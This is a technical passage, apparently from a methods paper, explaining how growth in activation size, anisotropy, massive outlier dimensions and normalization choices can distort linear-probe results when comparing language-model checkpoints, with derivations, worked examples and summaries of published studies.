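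The residual stream usually gets longer as each layer adds its output. If a token's starting vector and every layer's output have the same length and are all perpendicular to one another, the residual stream ends up √7 ≈ 2.6 times its starting length in the 6-layer model of the running example, and √37 ≈ 6.1 times in the 36-layer one. It grows faster when layer outputs point along the existing vector and shrinks when they point against it. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the growth can be almost proportional to the number of layers early in training, when the outputs point roughly along the token's starting vector.

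The measured growth in activation size across layers varies between models. Over the layers analyzed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the length of the residual vector grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3 8B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured an activation RMS of about 0.13 in the early layers of OLMo 2 1B, about 1.0 in the late layers and 1.66 in the last layer. Csordás and colleagues also saw rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. They point out that weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at every training step, discourages later layers from writing larger outputs to match this growth.

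### Why size can drift at little cost

Most current models normalize the residual stream before each block uses it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the vector's RMS. Both give the same output for *h* and 10*h*.

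Multiplying a token's starting vector and the output of every block by the same factor *c* leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Each block normalizes its input, so it computes the same thing as before and, after scaling, writes *c* times its old output. The final residual stream is *c* times as large, and the final normalization removes the factor. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, call this a normalization symmetry. When they gave the weight matrices learnable scale factors without weight decay, the RMS of the block outputs kept growing during training. A small decay on those factors stopped the growth.

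McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that activation size has almost no effect on a model's predictions but does change how it learns, because the gradient passing back through a normalization shrinks in proportion to 1/RMS. The claim about predictions fits some architectures better than others. In OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues normalize the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks instead of their inputs. Those blocks read the residual stream at its actual size, so size can affect what they compute.

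### The direction of change over training

Early evidence suggested that weights grow during training. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the overall size of the weights in 104 checkpoints of T5-base (220 million weights). That size grew as the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers. It also grew in small models with 38 million weights, whether they normalized before or after each block.

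Weight decay can halt or reverse this. At each step, the AdamW optimizer applies the gradient update and also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Velikanov and colleagues describe a balance between noise in the updates, which expands the weights, and decay, which shrinks them. At that balance, the size of the weights is proportional to √(η/λ). A run may end before reaching it. With Pythia's λ of 0.01, decay alone would shrink the weights to 24% of their starting size in Pythia-70M and only to 84% in Pythia-12B, even if the learning rate stayed at its peak for all 143,000 steps. These figures differ because the larger model has a lower learning rate, so two models from one suite can drift differently.

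McClendon and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on a model with 51 million weights. They continued training in several ways from a checkpoint near the point where activations were largest. Without weight decay, the median activation size kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined. They measured activations at the token that attracts the most attention, usually the first, so the tokens that probes read may behave differently.

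Weight size is also a poor stand-in for activation size, so a researcher has to measure the activations themselves. In the same model, the size of the weights that write the largest activation grew from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation shrank by about 19%.

### How size changes the penalty

The first section gave an example in which activations grew tenfold. The general case takes two lines of algebra. A logistic probe with an L2 penalty minimizes

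average loss(*y*, *w* · *h* + *b*) + (λ/2) ‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is the label, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ, from here on, is the strength of the probe's penalty. Replace every activation *h* by *c* *h*, and write the weights as *w* = *v*/*c*. Then *w* · (*c* *h*) = *v* · *h*, so the loss is what it was before with *v* in place of *w*, and the penalty becomes

(λ/2) ‖*v*‖² / *c*².

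Fitting a probe to activations scaled by a factor of *c* with penalty λ is equivalent to fitting it to the original activations with penalty λ/*c*². An 8-fold increase in activation size effectively weakens the penalty 64-fold, and halving the size makes it four times as strong.

With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, a logistic probe's weights stay close to zero and point in the mass-mean direction. As the penalty weakens, the probe fits the training sentences more closely. Larger activations weaken the penalty's effect, so they move the probe away from a mass-mean probe and toward an unpenalized one. This can raise the score when there are many examples per dimension and lower it when there are few.

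An unsuitable penalty can lower a probe's accuracy by as much as the differences between models. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed penalty with one tuned separately for each model, layer and property, on six models and six datasets. Tuning gained 3.1 points at the best layer and 3.5 points averaged over layers. They standardized the activations first, so size explains none of this gain, but the gain shows how much accuracy a probe can lose when a change in size makes a fixed penalty unsuitable. Averaged over the datasets, the tuned probe reached 85.0% on the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 86.9% on the 32-billion one, but the fixed penalty gave only 84.0% on the larger model. A researcher with a good penalty for the small model and a bad one for the large model would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

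Sometimes the penalty hardly matters. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested probes on TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables, with five penalties over a 10,000-fold range, which is equivalent to a 100-fold range in activation size. Moving the penalty tenfold in either direction from the default changed average accuracy by at most 0.012 at any layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 8 and 9 at all five penalties. The sweep takes little compute because the researcher only has to extract the activations once.

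A probe's direction can change while its score stays nearly the same. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B kept a training accuracy between 0.98 and 1.00 under four penalties, but the features with the largest weights changed. Activation size changes the effective strength of a fixed penalty, so the cosine between probe weights from two checkpoints can fall just because the activations changed size.

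### Fixed learning rates and step counts

Many probes have no penalty but train for a fixed number of steps, and activation size matters there too. Under gradient descent the update is *w* ← *w* − η*g*, where η is now the probe's learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *w*. For activations *c* *h* the gradient is *c* times the gradient that *v* = *c* *w* would have on the original activations. In terms of *v*, the update is

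*v* ← *v* − *c*²η × (gradient on the original activations).

When activations grow by a factor of *c*, the probe trains as if its learning rate were *c*² times as large, so an 8-fold increase in size multiplies the effective rate by 64. The probe may then overshoot and fail to converge. If the activations shrink, training may stop long before the probe has fitted the data.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which cancels one factor of *c*. The weights *w* move by about η per step regardless of activation size, so *v* moves by about *c*η. An 8-fold rise in *c* multiplies the effective learning rate by 8.

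| Probe | Effect of multiplying activations by *c* | Effect of an 8-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, L2 penalty, converged | penalty divided by *c*² | 64 times weaker |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | learning rate on the weights times *c*² | 64 times higher |
| Adam, fixed steps | learning rate on the weights times *c* | 8 times higher |
| Logistic, no penalty, converged | none | none |
| Mass-mean on centered activations | none | none |

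The constant *b* does not touch the activations, so its learning rate stays the same and the balance between *b* and the weights shifts.

Activation size has no effect on an unpenalized probe only if the probe has converged. Its weights are then *v*/*c*, and every prediction is the same as before. But Gao and colleagues point out that when a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, the unpenalized loss may have no minimum at finite weights. Scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so the result depends on when training stops. This almost certainly applies to the large model in the running example, whose probe has more weights than there are training sentences, so leaving out the penalty doesn't rule out an effect of activation size there.

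### Critical noise in OLMo 2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson's study shows how easily a change in activation size can be mistaken for a change in representation. It began with the problem of accuracy ceilings, since a probe that already scores 95% has little room to show further learning. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, using 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", with activations averaged over each sentence's tokens. The probes were trained at all 16 layers of 37 OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000.

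The proposed remedy was to measure how much noise a probe can tolerate. After training a probe on clean activations, Reblitz-Richardson added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations and measured the probe's accuracy again. Critical noise is the smallest σ that lowers accuracy below 0.6, chosen from a grid that runs from 0.1 to 100 in roughly threefold steps. If a layer's accuracy never falls below 0.6, its critical noise is set to 100.

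| Step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, mean of all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy is flat from step 4,000 onward, while critical noise falls to a quarter of its value and late layers withstand far more noise than early ones. These results alone do not show that the model's moral representations became more fragile during training, especially in the early layers.

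Activation size is a simpler explanation. Only the noise along the probe's direction affects its output. If a sentence lies a distance *m* on the correct side of the probe's boundary, the probe still classifies it correctly with probability Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If every sentence had the same *m*, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when σ is about 4*m*. Multiplying the activations by *c* multiplies every *m*, and therefore the critical noise, by *c*, even though the classes are as separable as before.

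Reblitz-Richardson checked for an effect of activation size by dividing the activations by their RMS, separately for each layer and checkpoint, then retraining the probes and adding noise on the new scale.

| | Raw | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean critical noise, step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Mean critical noise, step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| Ratio of late to early layers | 7.1 at step 36,000, up to 14.7 earlier | 1.8 to 3.1 |

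Rescaling removed the decline and most of the difference between layers. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining twofold ratio as a real difference in robustness, because rescaling equalizes the size of the activations but not their shape. The probe can withstand noise 14 times the RMS because a vector of 2,048 coordinates with an RMS of 1 has a length of about 45, and only the noise along one direction affects the probe's output.

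A second set of 200 pairs tested moral judgments that depend on the whole sentence, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Critical noise fell there too, from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, averaged over four random splits of the data. This easily met the criterion for a real decline that Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance, but rescaling removed the decline here as well. More splits would not have exposed the change in activation size, because every split used activations from the same checkpoints and so shared that change.

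### Comparisons at a fixed layer

Activation size also confounds comparisons of raw critical noise between checkpoints at a fixed layer, contrary to Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the confound is strictly between layers. Each mean in the study's table of raw values averages the same 16 layers, so it can fall between two checkpoints only if critical noise fell at some of those layers. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the means for the early and late layers fell by factors of 6 and 3. The decline vanished once each checkpoint had its own scale.

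Dividing the raw means by the rescaled ones suggests that activation RMS fell roughly fourfold between steps 4,000 and 36,000. The estimate is crude because it uses averages over layers and a coarse grid. Retraining the probes may also account for part of the difference. Each probe was trained for 50 passes through the data with Adam, at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and with no penalty, so the size of the activations affected how far it trained. A fourfold fall would make a fixed L2 penalty 16 times stronger, so a correction that assumes activations grow would go in the wrong direction. The direction may also differ between models. In OLMo 3 7B, raw mean critical noise rose from 2.9 at the start to 6.2 at step 1.4 million, but Reblitz-Richardson did not rescale those checkpoints.

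Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint can also differ in activation size. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B from step 1,000 on three kinds of text: moral stories, repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and a general control text. Probe accuracy was about the same for all three models (0.74 to 0.75), but critical noise was lowest for the one trained on declarations. A later check found that activation RMS in the declarations model was about 10% lower on average, and 15 to 20% lower in deep layers, although the study had first assumed that the three models' activation scales were nearly identical by design.

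Reblitz-Richardson then computed critical noise directly from the distances to the probe's boundary, which avoids the grid.

| | Trained on declarations | Other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Activation RMS | 2.21 | 2.42 and 2.45 |
| Critical noise, raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Critical noise, rescaled | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The declarations model remained the most fragile. Rescaling reduced its gap to the stories model by about two-thirds, from 1.34 to 0.44, and the confidence interval for the remaining gap (0.01 to 0.91) barely excludes zero.

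The two-thirds figure overstates how much of the gap came from the difference in activation size. Rescaled critical noise is in multiples of RMS, and dividing by an RMS of about 2.4 would have reduced a gap of 1.34 to about 0.56 even if activations had been the same size in all three models. Percentage gaps avoid this problem because they don't depend on the unit. The declarations model was 29 to 37% below the others in raw units and 22 to 27% below after rescaling, so the difference in activation size explains between a quarter and a third of the gap.

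### Rescaling, tuning and reporting

The working rule is to rescale the activations, tune the penalty again for each model, and report activation RMS beside the score. For every model, layer and checkpoint, the researcher subtracts the average training activation, then divides all the results by a single number, their RMS. Without the subtraction, a large shift shared by all activations would inflate the RMS without making the sentences easier to separate, since the probe's constant *b* can absorb the shift. The researcher computes the average and the RMS from the training sentences only and applies them unchanged to the test sentences. The calculation should exclude the very large activations of beginning-of-text tokens unless the probe reads them.

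Dividing all activations by the same number changes only their units, while scaling each coordinate separately or whitening changes their shape. Some researchers instead divide each activation by its own length. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) found that doing this before fitting penalized probes improved accuracy marginally. It also discards any information about the label in the activation's length, so the score measures only how well the probe predicts the label from the activation's direction.

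Even after rescaling, one penalty does not suit every width. At an RMS of 1, an activation vector has length √*d*, which is 23 in the small model of the running example and 72 in the large one. If the distance between the classes grows in the same proportion, a fixed penalty is ten times weaker on the large model. The researcher should therefore choose the penalty separately for each model and checkpoint, using the 400 sentences set aside for choosing the layer, and widen the range of candidates if the best one lies at its edge. After choosing the penalty, Gao and colleagues refit on the combined training and validation data and multiply the penalty by the ratio of the old sample size to the new, which is 1,200/1,600 in the running example.

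In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at 37 depths of Qwen3 4B and built the rescaling into the penalty. They centered the activations and set each penalty to a candidate value times the variance along the direction of greatest variance. Multiplying the activations by *c* multiplies that variance by *c*², which cancels the division by *c*² in the derivation above, so a candidate value has the same effect however the activations are scaled. However, the same candidate value gives a stronger penalty to a layer with one dominant direction than to a layer of equal RMS whose activations spread evenly across directions.

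Papers should report the activation RMS from before rescaling, for each checkpoint and layer. If it changes along with the probe score in a study that used one penalty throughout, refitting the probes for the first and last checkpoints on rescaled activations with tuned penalties takes little compute and shows how much of the trend remains.

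## Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and the choice of normalization

Dividing all activations by their RMS gives checkpoints the same overall scale but doesn't change how their variation is distributed across directions. One checkpoint's activations may still vary along hundreds of directions while another's are strongly anisotropic, with nearly all the variation in two or three. A probe that is regularized, trained for a fixed number of steps, or built from class averages can then score the two checkpoints differently even if the property is equally separable in both.

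### Measuring the shape

Researchers use "anisotropy" for two things. One is an offset of the whole cloud of activations from the origin. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2 XL activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary words that best matched each average. All three averages gave the same five words, among them "enormous" and "immense". After they subtracted the overall mean, which had hidden the differences between genres, science fiction gave "interstellar" and sports gave "victorious". An offset does little harm to most probes, because taking the difference between class averages cancels it and a fitted intercept absorbs it.

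The other meaning is uneven variance around the mean, and this one is harder to deal with. The usual measure is the participation ratio. If *v*₁, …, *v*_d are the variances along the principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

participation ratio = (*v*₁ + … + *v*_d)² / (*v*₁² + … + *v*_d²).

If *k* directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio is *k*. If one direction of a 2,048-wide space holds 90% of the variance and the other 2,047 share the rest evenly, the ratio is only about 1.2. With total variance scaled to 1, its numerator is 1 and its denominator is about 0.81. As *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) notes, the ratio can be calculated from the traces of the covariance matrix and its square, without computing eigenvalues.

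Another measure, RankMe, takes the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. It gives about 3.0 in the same example, because entropy gives more weight to the long tail of small directions. Both numbers are correct, so a paper that reports an "effective rank" should name the measure it used.

The estimated participation ratio also depends on the number of sentences, *N*. Its reciprocal is roughly 1/*N* plus the reciprocal of the true ratio. In the running example, perfectly isotropic activations would have an estimated ratio of about 390 in the small model and 1,200 in the large one, when the true ratios are 512 and 5,120. A true ratio of 27 would be estimated at 26.6. The estimate is therefore good for strongly anisotropic activations and poor for isotropic ones, and a comparison should use the same number of sentences throughout.

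### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In trained transformers, much of the unevenness comes from a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme cases massive activations and reports values up to 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two coordinates (1415 and 2533), on the starting token and the first period or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input.

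A researcher who ends every sentence with a period, so that the last token is comparable across tokenizers, may be probing the token where a model like LLaMA2-7B has its massive activations. Centering removes the constant part of these activations, but a coordinate with a value of 1,000 that varies by 1% between sentences still has a spread of 10, which is large next to coordinates with a spread of 1.

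The outliers line up with individual coordinates, which is odd because the residual stream has no built-in axes. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which scales the update of each weight separately. Which coordinates become outliers is largely a matter of chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. Within the standard run, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000 and stayed there. Finding an outlier coordinate in one model therefore doesn't help predict which coordinates will be outliers in another, even one with the same architecture and data.

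The outliers also grow relative to the other coordinates during training. At the token that attracts the most attention, the top three coordinates of Pythia-410M held 55% of the vector's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. If each vector were divided by its length before probing, the other 1,021 coordinates together would have a length of 0.67 at the first checkpoint and 0.10 at the second, so any signal they carry would shrink almost sevenfold in the probe's input.

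Outlier dimensions also depend on model size and training recipe. Across Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, McClendon and colleagues found that the gap between the largest coordinate and the median one grew with size. In their own 51-million-weight model, the peak of the massive activation scaled roughly as one over the square root of the weight decay, so ten times the decay would make the peak about a third as high. They trained at a decay of 0.1, and Pythia used 0.01. Comparisons across model families, or across sizes within a family, therefore include differences in outliers that are unrelated to the property being probed.

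A single token with a very large activation can make a whole text's activations look one-dimensional. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along one direction. If the first token's activation has squared length *M* and the others have a total of *R*, that share is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*). In a 100-token text where the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the bound is 99.99%, whatever directions the others point in.

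They then tested whether the first token causes the effect. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first feed-forward block writes to that token. The length of its vector stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths, and the entropy of the matrix stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In models that build up the massive activation in several stages, such as Pythia-410M, they had to remove all the stages to get the full effect.

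### How the shape changes during training

Studies of activation shape across checkpoints appear to contradict one another, mainly because they measure different sets of vectors.

| Study | Vectors measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | every token of a text, including the first | in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, entropy drops around step 1,000 and stays low |
| Li and colleagues | the last token of many texts | effective rank falls, rises, then falls again |
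| Song and colleagues | tokens within one long document, without the first few or unusually large ones | participation ratio of 27 at the end of Pythia-1.4B's training |

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used RankMe to measure the effective rank of activations across OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints. During learning-rate warmup, the activations collapse onto a few directions. Their effective rank then grows two- to threefold, and later shrinks as variance concentrates along the leading directions. Loss falls almost steadily throughout. They found the same sequence at intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and OLMo 2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and contraction later in training.

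The middle of a run is thus the most isotropic part. Other things equal, a penalized probe will read a low-variance property more easily there than at the end, and its curve could rise and dip for that reason alone. This is an inference from Li and colleagues' results, which cover activations and the models' test scores but not probes. Fine-tuning also changes the shape of the activation distribution. In a Llama model, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it.

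Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, looked for the cause of anisotropy in the gradients. For ten models, they compared how much of the gradient fell along the directions in which early activations varied most with how much fell along the same number of other directions. Early in training, the high-variance directions often received at least ten times as much gradient per direction. They conclude that training introduces anisotropy early and that it then persists, and that the effect is weaker in encoder models, especially EuroBERT, than in decoder models.

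The timing is less certain than that conclusion suggests, because "early" meant the first 30% of training. In Pythia, that runs to about step 43,000, well past the point where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the collapse. The decline later in training also doesn't occur at every layer. In EuroBERT-610M, the ratio fell from about 21 to 1.6 at the last layer but rose from 69 to 256 after the first layer.

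Typical anisotropy differs between models, though perhaps less than width does. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured eight trained models from five families, with widths from 1,536 to 5,120. In the second half of the network, the participation ratio settled near 117 in all eight, which is 2 to 8% of the width. Their figure of 27 for Pythia-1.4B comes from shorter inputs, and they caution against comparing it with the 117.

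If these figures carry over to a probe's sentences, they help explain why wide models need fewer examples than the round-cloud formula predicts. Suppose the activations of a 2,048-wide model spread evenly over just 27 directions, and the class difference lies within them. With 1,600 sentences and a true separation of 2, a mass-mean probe would lose under 1% of the separation, compared with 34% if the activations spread evenly over all 2,048 directions. Real activations fall in between because they also have a long tail of directions with little variance. Variation between the tokens of a document also differs from variation between sentences, so the researcher should compute the ratio on the vectors the probe will use.

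### How a probe depends on shape

Ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus an L2 penalty of strength λ, has an exact solution and is close enough to a penalized logistic probe to show the effect of the penalty. Along a principal direction with variance *v*, a ridge probe learns a share *v*/(*v* + λ) of the weight it would have without the penalty. Stopping early has much the same effect, with a share of 1 − (1 − η*v*)^*t* after *t* steps of gradient descent at learning rate η.

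| Variance of the direction | Share learned with λ = 1 | Share learned after 100 steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

A property that lies along the third direction is nearly undetectable by both probes, even if it separates the classes cleanly. The directions with the most variance also don't always carry the most information. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from Pythia-1B's activations, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 0.225, about chance for four answer choices.

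A mass-mean probe has no regularization penalty, but it ignores the covariance. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹δ, the solution of linear discriminant analysis. The mass-mean probe uses δ itself, which, as von Rütte and colleagues note, is the special case where the variance is the same in all directions. It weights each direction by its class difference alone, so the scatter in a direction with very large variance can dominate the score.

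How much anisotropy matters in practice is disputed. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer is correct. After the activations were projected onto a few directions chosen with the help of the labels, five geometric classifiers, some of which model the covariance, came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe on nine models. The paper concludes that the classes differ by a shift in the mean and that modeling covariance gains nothing. That may be true inside the projection, where the choice of directions had already dealt with most of the anisotropy. On the raw activations, a difference of means reached an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.91, and the projection added between 0.034 and 0.081.

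With fewer examples than dimensions, even an unpenalized probe trained to convergence depends on the geometry of the activations. Suppose a regression probe is trained on a single activation, (1, 1), with target 1. Many pairs of weights fit it exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, (0.5, 0.5). A new sentence with activation (1, 0) then scores 0.5. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten everywhere, the training activation becomes (10, 1) and the smallest weights become (10/101, 1/101). The new sentence, now at (10, 0), scores 0.99, even though rescaling hasn't changed the information in the activations. The large model in the running example is in this situation, with 5,120 probe weights and 1,600 sentences.

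### A ranking that reverses

The choice of normalization can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints, even in an example with only two coordinates. At the early checkpoint, the first coordinate averages +1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones, with a spread of 1 within each class. The second is noise with a spread of 1. At the late checkpoint, the first coordinate has become an outlier, with class averages of ±2 and a spread of 4. The second is small but separates the classes well, with averages of ±0.2 and a spread of 0.1.

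The best linear probe gets 98.0% of sentences right at the late checkpoint, against 84.1% at the early one. A ridge probe with λ = 1 gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its class average / (within-class variance + 1). On the raw late activations, this is 2/17 ≈ 0.118 for the outlier and 0.2/1.01 ≈ 0.198 for the clean coordinate. A grammatical sentence then scores 0.275 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.471, so the probe is right 72.0% of the time.

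Standardizing divides each coordinate by its overall standard deviation, which is 4.47 for the outlier and 0.224 for the clean coordinate. The class means become ±0.447 for the outlier and ±0.894 for the clean coordinate, and the within-class variances become 0.8 and 0.2. The probe's weights are now 0.248 and 0.745. The mean scores for the two classes are ±0.778, with a within-class standard deviation of 0.401, and accuracy rises to 97.4%.

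| Probe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear probe | 84.1% | 98.0% |
| Ridge, λ = 1, raw activations | 84.1% | 72.0% |
| Ridge, λ = 1, divided by RMS | 84.1% | 69.6% |
| Ridge, λ = 1, standardized | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Mass-mean, raw activations | 84.1% | 69.3% |
| Mass-mean, standardized | 84.1% | 96.1% |

Dividing by the RMS corrects for a difference in overall size, but here it makes things slightly worse, because the outlier dominates the RMS and the division shrinks the clean coordinate too. Tuning the penalty works, and with λ = 0.01 the probe on raw activations reaches 97.8%. But this calculation assumes unlimited sentences. With 1,600 sentences and thousands of noisy directions, a penalty weak enough to let the probe use the clean coordinate will also let it fit noise.

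Standardization worked because the outlier direction happened to lie along a single coordinate. If both checkpoints' activations are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the two old ones. At the late checkpoint, the new coordinates have almost equal spreads, so standardizing changes hardly anything and the ridge probe falls back to 70%. The early checkpoint still gives 84.1%, so the ranking reverses again. Massive activations occur in individual coordinates, so standardizing is a reasonable defense against them, but it helps much less against a dominant direction that mixes many coordinates.

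### Which changes a probe can ignore

A refitted probe can compensate for any invertible linear change *A* of the activations, including stretching and shearing, not only rotations. If the old weights were *w*, the weights *w*′ = (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* give every sentence the same score as before, so the lowest training loss a linear probe can reach doesn't change. An unpenalized probe with a unique best fit will find those weights. A penalty on the length of the weights can change the fit, however, because *w*′ is as long as *w* for every *w* only if *A* is a rotation or reflection. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table, which covers probes on unnormalized activations.

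| Probe | Shift | Uniform rescaling | Rotation | General linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, threshold midway between the classes | ignores | ignores | ignores | affected |
| Logistic, L2 penalty on *w* only, converged | ignores | affected | ignores | affected |
| Logistic, no penalty, converged, classes overlap | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Logistic, no penalty, more weights than examples, gradient descent | affected | affected | ignores | affected |
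| Any of the logistic probes, Adam, stopped early | affected | affected | affected | affected |

Rotation matters in the last row because of Adam's separate scaling for each weight.

A normalization helps by mapping the changed and unchanged activations to the same vectors, or to vectors that differ only in ways that don't affect the probe. It can also make the probe sensitive to a change that would not otherwise affect it.

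| Normalization | What it removes | What it can destroy | Effect on the probes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | as in the table above |
| Mean-centering, with the training average | the shared offset | nothing a linear probe with a constant could use | all ignore shifts |
| Per-token centering, with the average of each vector's own coordinates | the part of each vector along the all-ones direction | any signal along that direction | all ignore shifts along that one direction, even if they differ by token; rotation now matters |
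| Unit length | each vector's length | any signal in the length | all ignore rescaling, even by a different factor for each token; shifts now matter |
| Per-coordinate standardization | the offset and differences in spread between coordinates | nothing linear, but it enlarges coordinates that hold only noise | all ignore shifts and a separate rescaling of each coordinate; rotation now matters to mass-mean and penalized probes |
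| The model's own layer norm | length and, with LayerNorm, the all-ones part | the same as per-token centering and unit length | all ignore rescaling by token; learned gains reweight the coordinates |
| Whitening (rescaling until the covariance is the identity) | the offset and all differences in variance and correlation | nothing linear if examples outnumber dimensions, but it enlarges small noisy directions | with enough examples, mass-mean and converged penalized probes ignore all four changes |
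| PCA, keeping the top components | the offset and the low-variance directions | any signal in those directions | all ignore shifts; a general linear change now matters to every probe |

Scaling to unit length is the normalization most likely to cause unnoticed problems. If the activations have a large offset, every vector points in nearly the same direction, and dividing by length shrinks the differences between sentences by an amount that depends on the offset. If the offset grows during training, the classes move closer together on the unit sphere. Subtracting the training-set mean before normalizing avoids this.

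The model's own layer norm is attractive because its output is the input to the next block. Ferrando and colleagues describe LayerNorm as projecting each vector onto the plane perpendicular to the all-ones direction and moving it onto a sphere of radius √*d*. It then applies learned gains, which change with training. In McClendon and colleagues' model, the gain on the massive coordinate fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, while the typical coordinate ended at 1.25. A probe applied after the layer norm therefore receives activations that are scaled differently at every checkpoint. The effect on a single model's score may be small. Von Rütte and colleagues found activations taken after the layer norm marginally better for detecting concepts, and *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025) reports no gain from applying an image encoder's final norm before a linear probe, but neither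 study compared checkpoints.

Whitening makes most probes insensitive to any linear change in the representations, but it fails when there are too few sentences. After centering, 1,600 sentences span at most 1,599 of the large model's 5,120 dimensions. Full whitening within that span puts all training sentences at the same distance from each other, so these distances no longer contain any information about the classes. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance before dividing, but this constant acts like a penalty that the researcher must tune for each model.

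### Batch normalization before the probe

Vision researchers ran into this problem earlier, and many of them place a batch-normalization layer between the frozen network and the linear classifier, as *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) does. The layer standardizes each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation of the current training batch, and it has no learned gain or offset. Its stated purpose is to put the features of different model variants on a common scale, so that one learning rate works for all of them.

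After training, the normalization layer can be merged into the classifier's weights and bias, so the probe is still linear and can represent exactly the same boundaries. But the layer changes how the optimizer reaches a solution, which matters even without a penalty, as in the paper's recipe, which sets weight decay to zero. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) still puts such a layer before its 100-class probe.

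*StableRep* (2023) shows that the layer can affect a comparison across training. It used linear probes to classify ImageNet photographs from the features of a model pretrained for 35 or 105 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Pretraining | With the extra layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 epochs | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| 105 epochs | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Gain from longer pretraining | 1.7 points | 4.0 points |

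Adding the layer to the probe removes more than half of the gain from longer pretraining, even though the recipe already searched over nine learning rates and used no weight decay. The paper suggests that the layer helps when pretraining hasn't converged. If so, this confound is especially likely to affect studies of language-model checkpoints, because most of their checkpoints come from unfinished training.

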